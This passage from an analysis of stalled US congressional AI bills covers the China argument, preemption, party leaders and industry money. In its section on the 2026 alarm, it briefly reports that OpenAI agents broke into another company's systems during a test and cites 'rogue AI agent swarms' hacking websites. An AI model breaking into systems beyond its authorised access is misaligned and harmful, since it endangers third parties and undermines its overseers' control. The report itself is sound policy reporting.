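| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Ban AI companions for minors; require age checks | Proposal as of September 2026 |
| No Robot Bosses Act | Democrats | Disclosure and testing of software used to manage workers | Not enacted |
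| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing before release | Sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, incident reports and risk plans | Sent to two House committees in July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Shutdown ability and federal power to order its use | Introduced in July 2026 |

Most of these bills had sponsors from both parties, so members did not need the China issue to work together. A member who fears China can evidently still want to regulate American AI companies. *What Washington Says About AGI* describes Moran as worried about AI's dangers and also very focused on China, and Hawley holds both views too.

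### Members who cited China against regulation

Several members have cited China to argue against AI rules. In April 2025 Obernolte opened a House hearing on DeepSeek by warning against "burdensome regulations when competitors like China are racing ahead", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He called for "light-touch" governance that still guarded against misuse. Fifteen months later he nevertheless introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill applies to few companies, which his concern about burdensome regulations may explain.

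South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace has said that if the United States falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". This is close to a pure case of crowding out, since it makes every domestic harm look minor. Her ranking of the risks follows if she is right about the stakes, but the claim that a particular safeguard would make the country fall behind would need separate evidence.

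Speaker Mike Johnson is the most important example because he controls the House floor. In September 2026 he told reporters that AI had to be safe but that companies wanting to slow down could do so themselves. NPR quoted him saying that Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI development, "because then we will lose our edge to China". He was answering calls for a halt, but the main bipartisan bills proposed audits, testing and emergency powers, so his reply on China didn't address most of what his own members had proposed. He also objected more broadly that Congress should not "smother American innovation".

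President Trump made the comparison even more directly in a post that week, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax and saying that Chinese president Xi Jinping would do nothing to stand in AI's way (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). China regulates chatbots heavily, so Trump's description was at best incomplete. Most of the post was about other things, including the bankruptcy he thought strong rules would cause and the economic value of data centers.

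*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", and points to how readily AI companies adopted national security language in their advice to the White House. The argument clearly has influence, but "nearly irresistible" overstates it. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, and many Republicans who accept the China threat have sponsored AI rules.

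### Other reasons the bills stalled

The dispute over preemption is probably the largest obstacle to the frontier bills. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, called preemption "one of the most difficult things that we navigate", citing the difficulty of complying with 50 sets of rules.

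China may affect these bills indirectly, since supporters of preempting state laws have cited the threat from China to try to persuade colleagues. But they also want to lower companies' costs and stop Democratic states from setting national policy, and they would want both even without a Chinese rival.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (June 2026) described a split between those who want compromise and those who want sweeping rules, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Some Democrats don't want to look hostile to the industry. When Mathur sent members her classifications, so many Democratic offices objected to the label "critical" that she moved a dozen members out of that category. One of them, Dave Min of California, had earlier told a roundtable that he feared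 "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects.

Committee jurisdiction is another possible cause. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, each for the parts within its jurisdiction (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The kill switch bill gives roles to three officials whose agencies answer to different committees. In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal sit on Judiciary, which handles criminal law, whereas rules for companies usually go through Commerce, which Cruz chairs. Yet committees were not the main obstacle in the House that autumn. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the floor.

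Party leaders are therefore a better explanation for the final delay. NPR described leaders in both parties as indifferent to the main proposals. Republicans lacked a common position, and Democrats expected to win at least one chamber in November, which gave them a reason to wait. Trump's opposition also discouraged Republicans. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress". In 2024, before Trump returned to office, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats on a House task force had agreed on 85 recommendations for AI policy.

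The effect of industry money is harder to judge. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Sums this large could make members cautious, but companies do not all want the same thing. By September 2026 leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly supporting independent assessment of how they develop AI. Their support did not get a bill to the floor, which suggests that opposition from the leading laboratories was no longer the main barrier to such assessment.

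The China argument probably contributed to the delay of frontier AI bills, mostly by giving leaders a respectable reason to refuse them, but the evidence that it caused the delay is weak. Johnson had blocked the Kids Online Safety Act on free-speech grounds, and the chatbot and workplace bills stalled over issues that had little to do with China.

### The alarm of 2026

Members of Congress had worried about AI's dangers for years, but incidents in 2026 made those dangers harder to dismiss. In April, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill days later, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

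In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Within about a week, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their testing bill. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and systems, and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, speaking separately at the same Washington event, both called for restrictions on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately to slow things down. Solender observed that Congress now tends to cooperate across party lines mainly in crises, and gave the CHIPS and Science Act, passed after the pandemic, as an example.

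Members of Congress were coming to see American AI as a common danger, much as they had seen China. The new agreement had a similar weakness, because members frightened by the same events wanted different remedies. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) called consensus on federal rules "almost unimaginable this year". Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the election.

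The House did act on electricity prices, which voters in both parties blamed partly on data centers. On September 16 it passed a bill that would make state regulators consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. States could reject the standard. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called the bill "relatively toothless" and the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Members found it easier to act on the cost of power than on the risk of losing control of AI, perhaps because voters could see that cost in their electricity bills.

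### What the new House inherits

Every bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but committees will have to vote again, including on the 11 bills Saxena counted. Democrats won the House in the November 2026 election, so they will decide which bills come to a vote there. Lieu belongs to a group of House Democrats that has been preparing AI policies for a Democratic majority.

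These bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. That will require Republican votes and probably some agreement on state laws, which has so far been the hardest part. The more modest bills on children and chatbots may be easier to pass, since the Senate Commerce Committee approved its package unanimously.

Lieu has also proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders. Such a committee could give members one place to study risks that now fall under several committees. But if the House models it on the Select Committee on China, it will not be able to advance bills itself.
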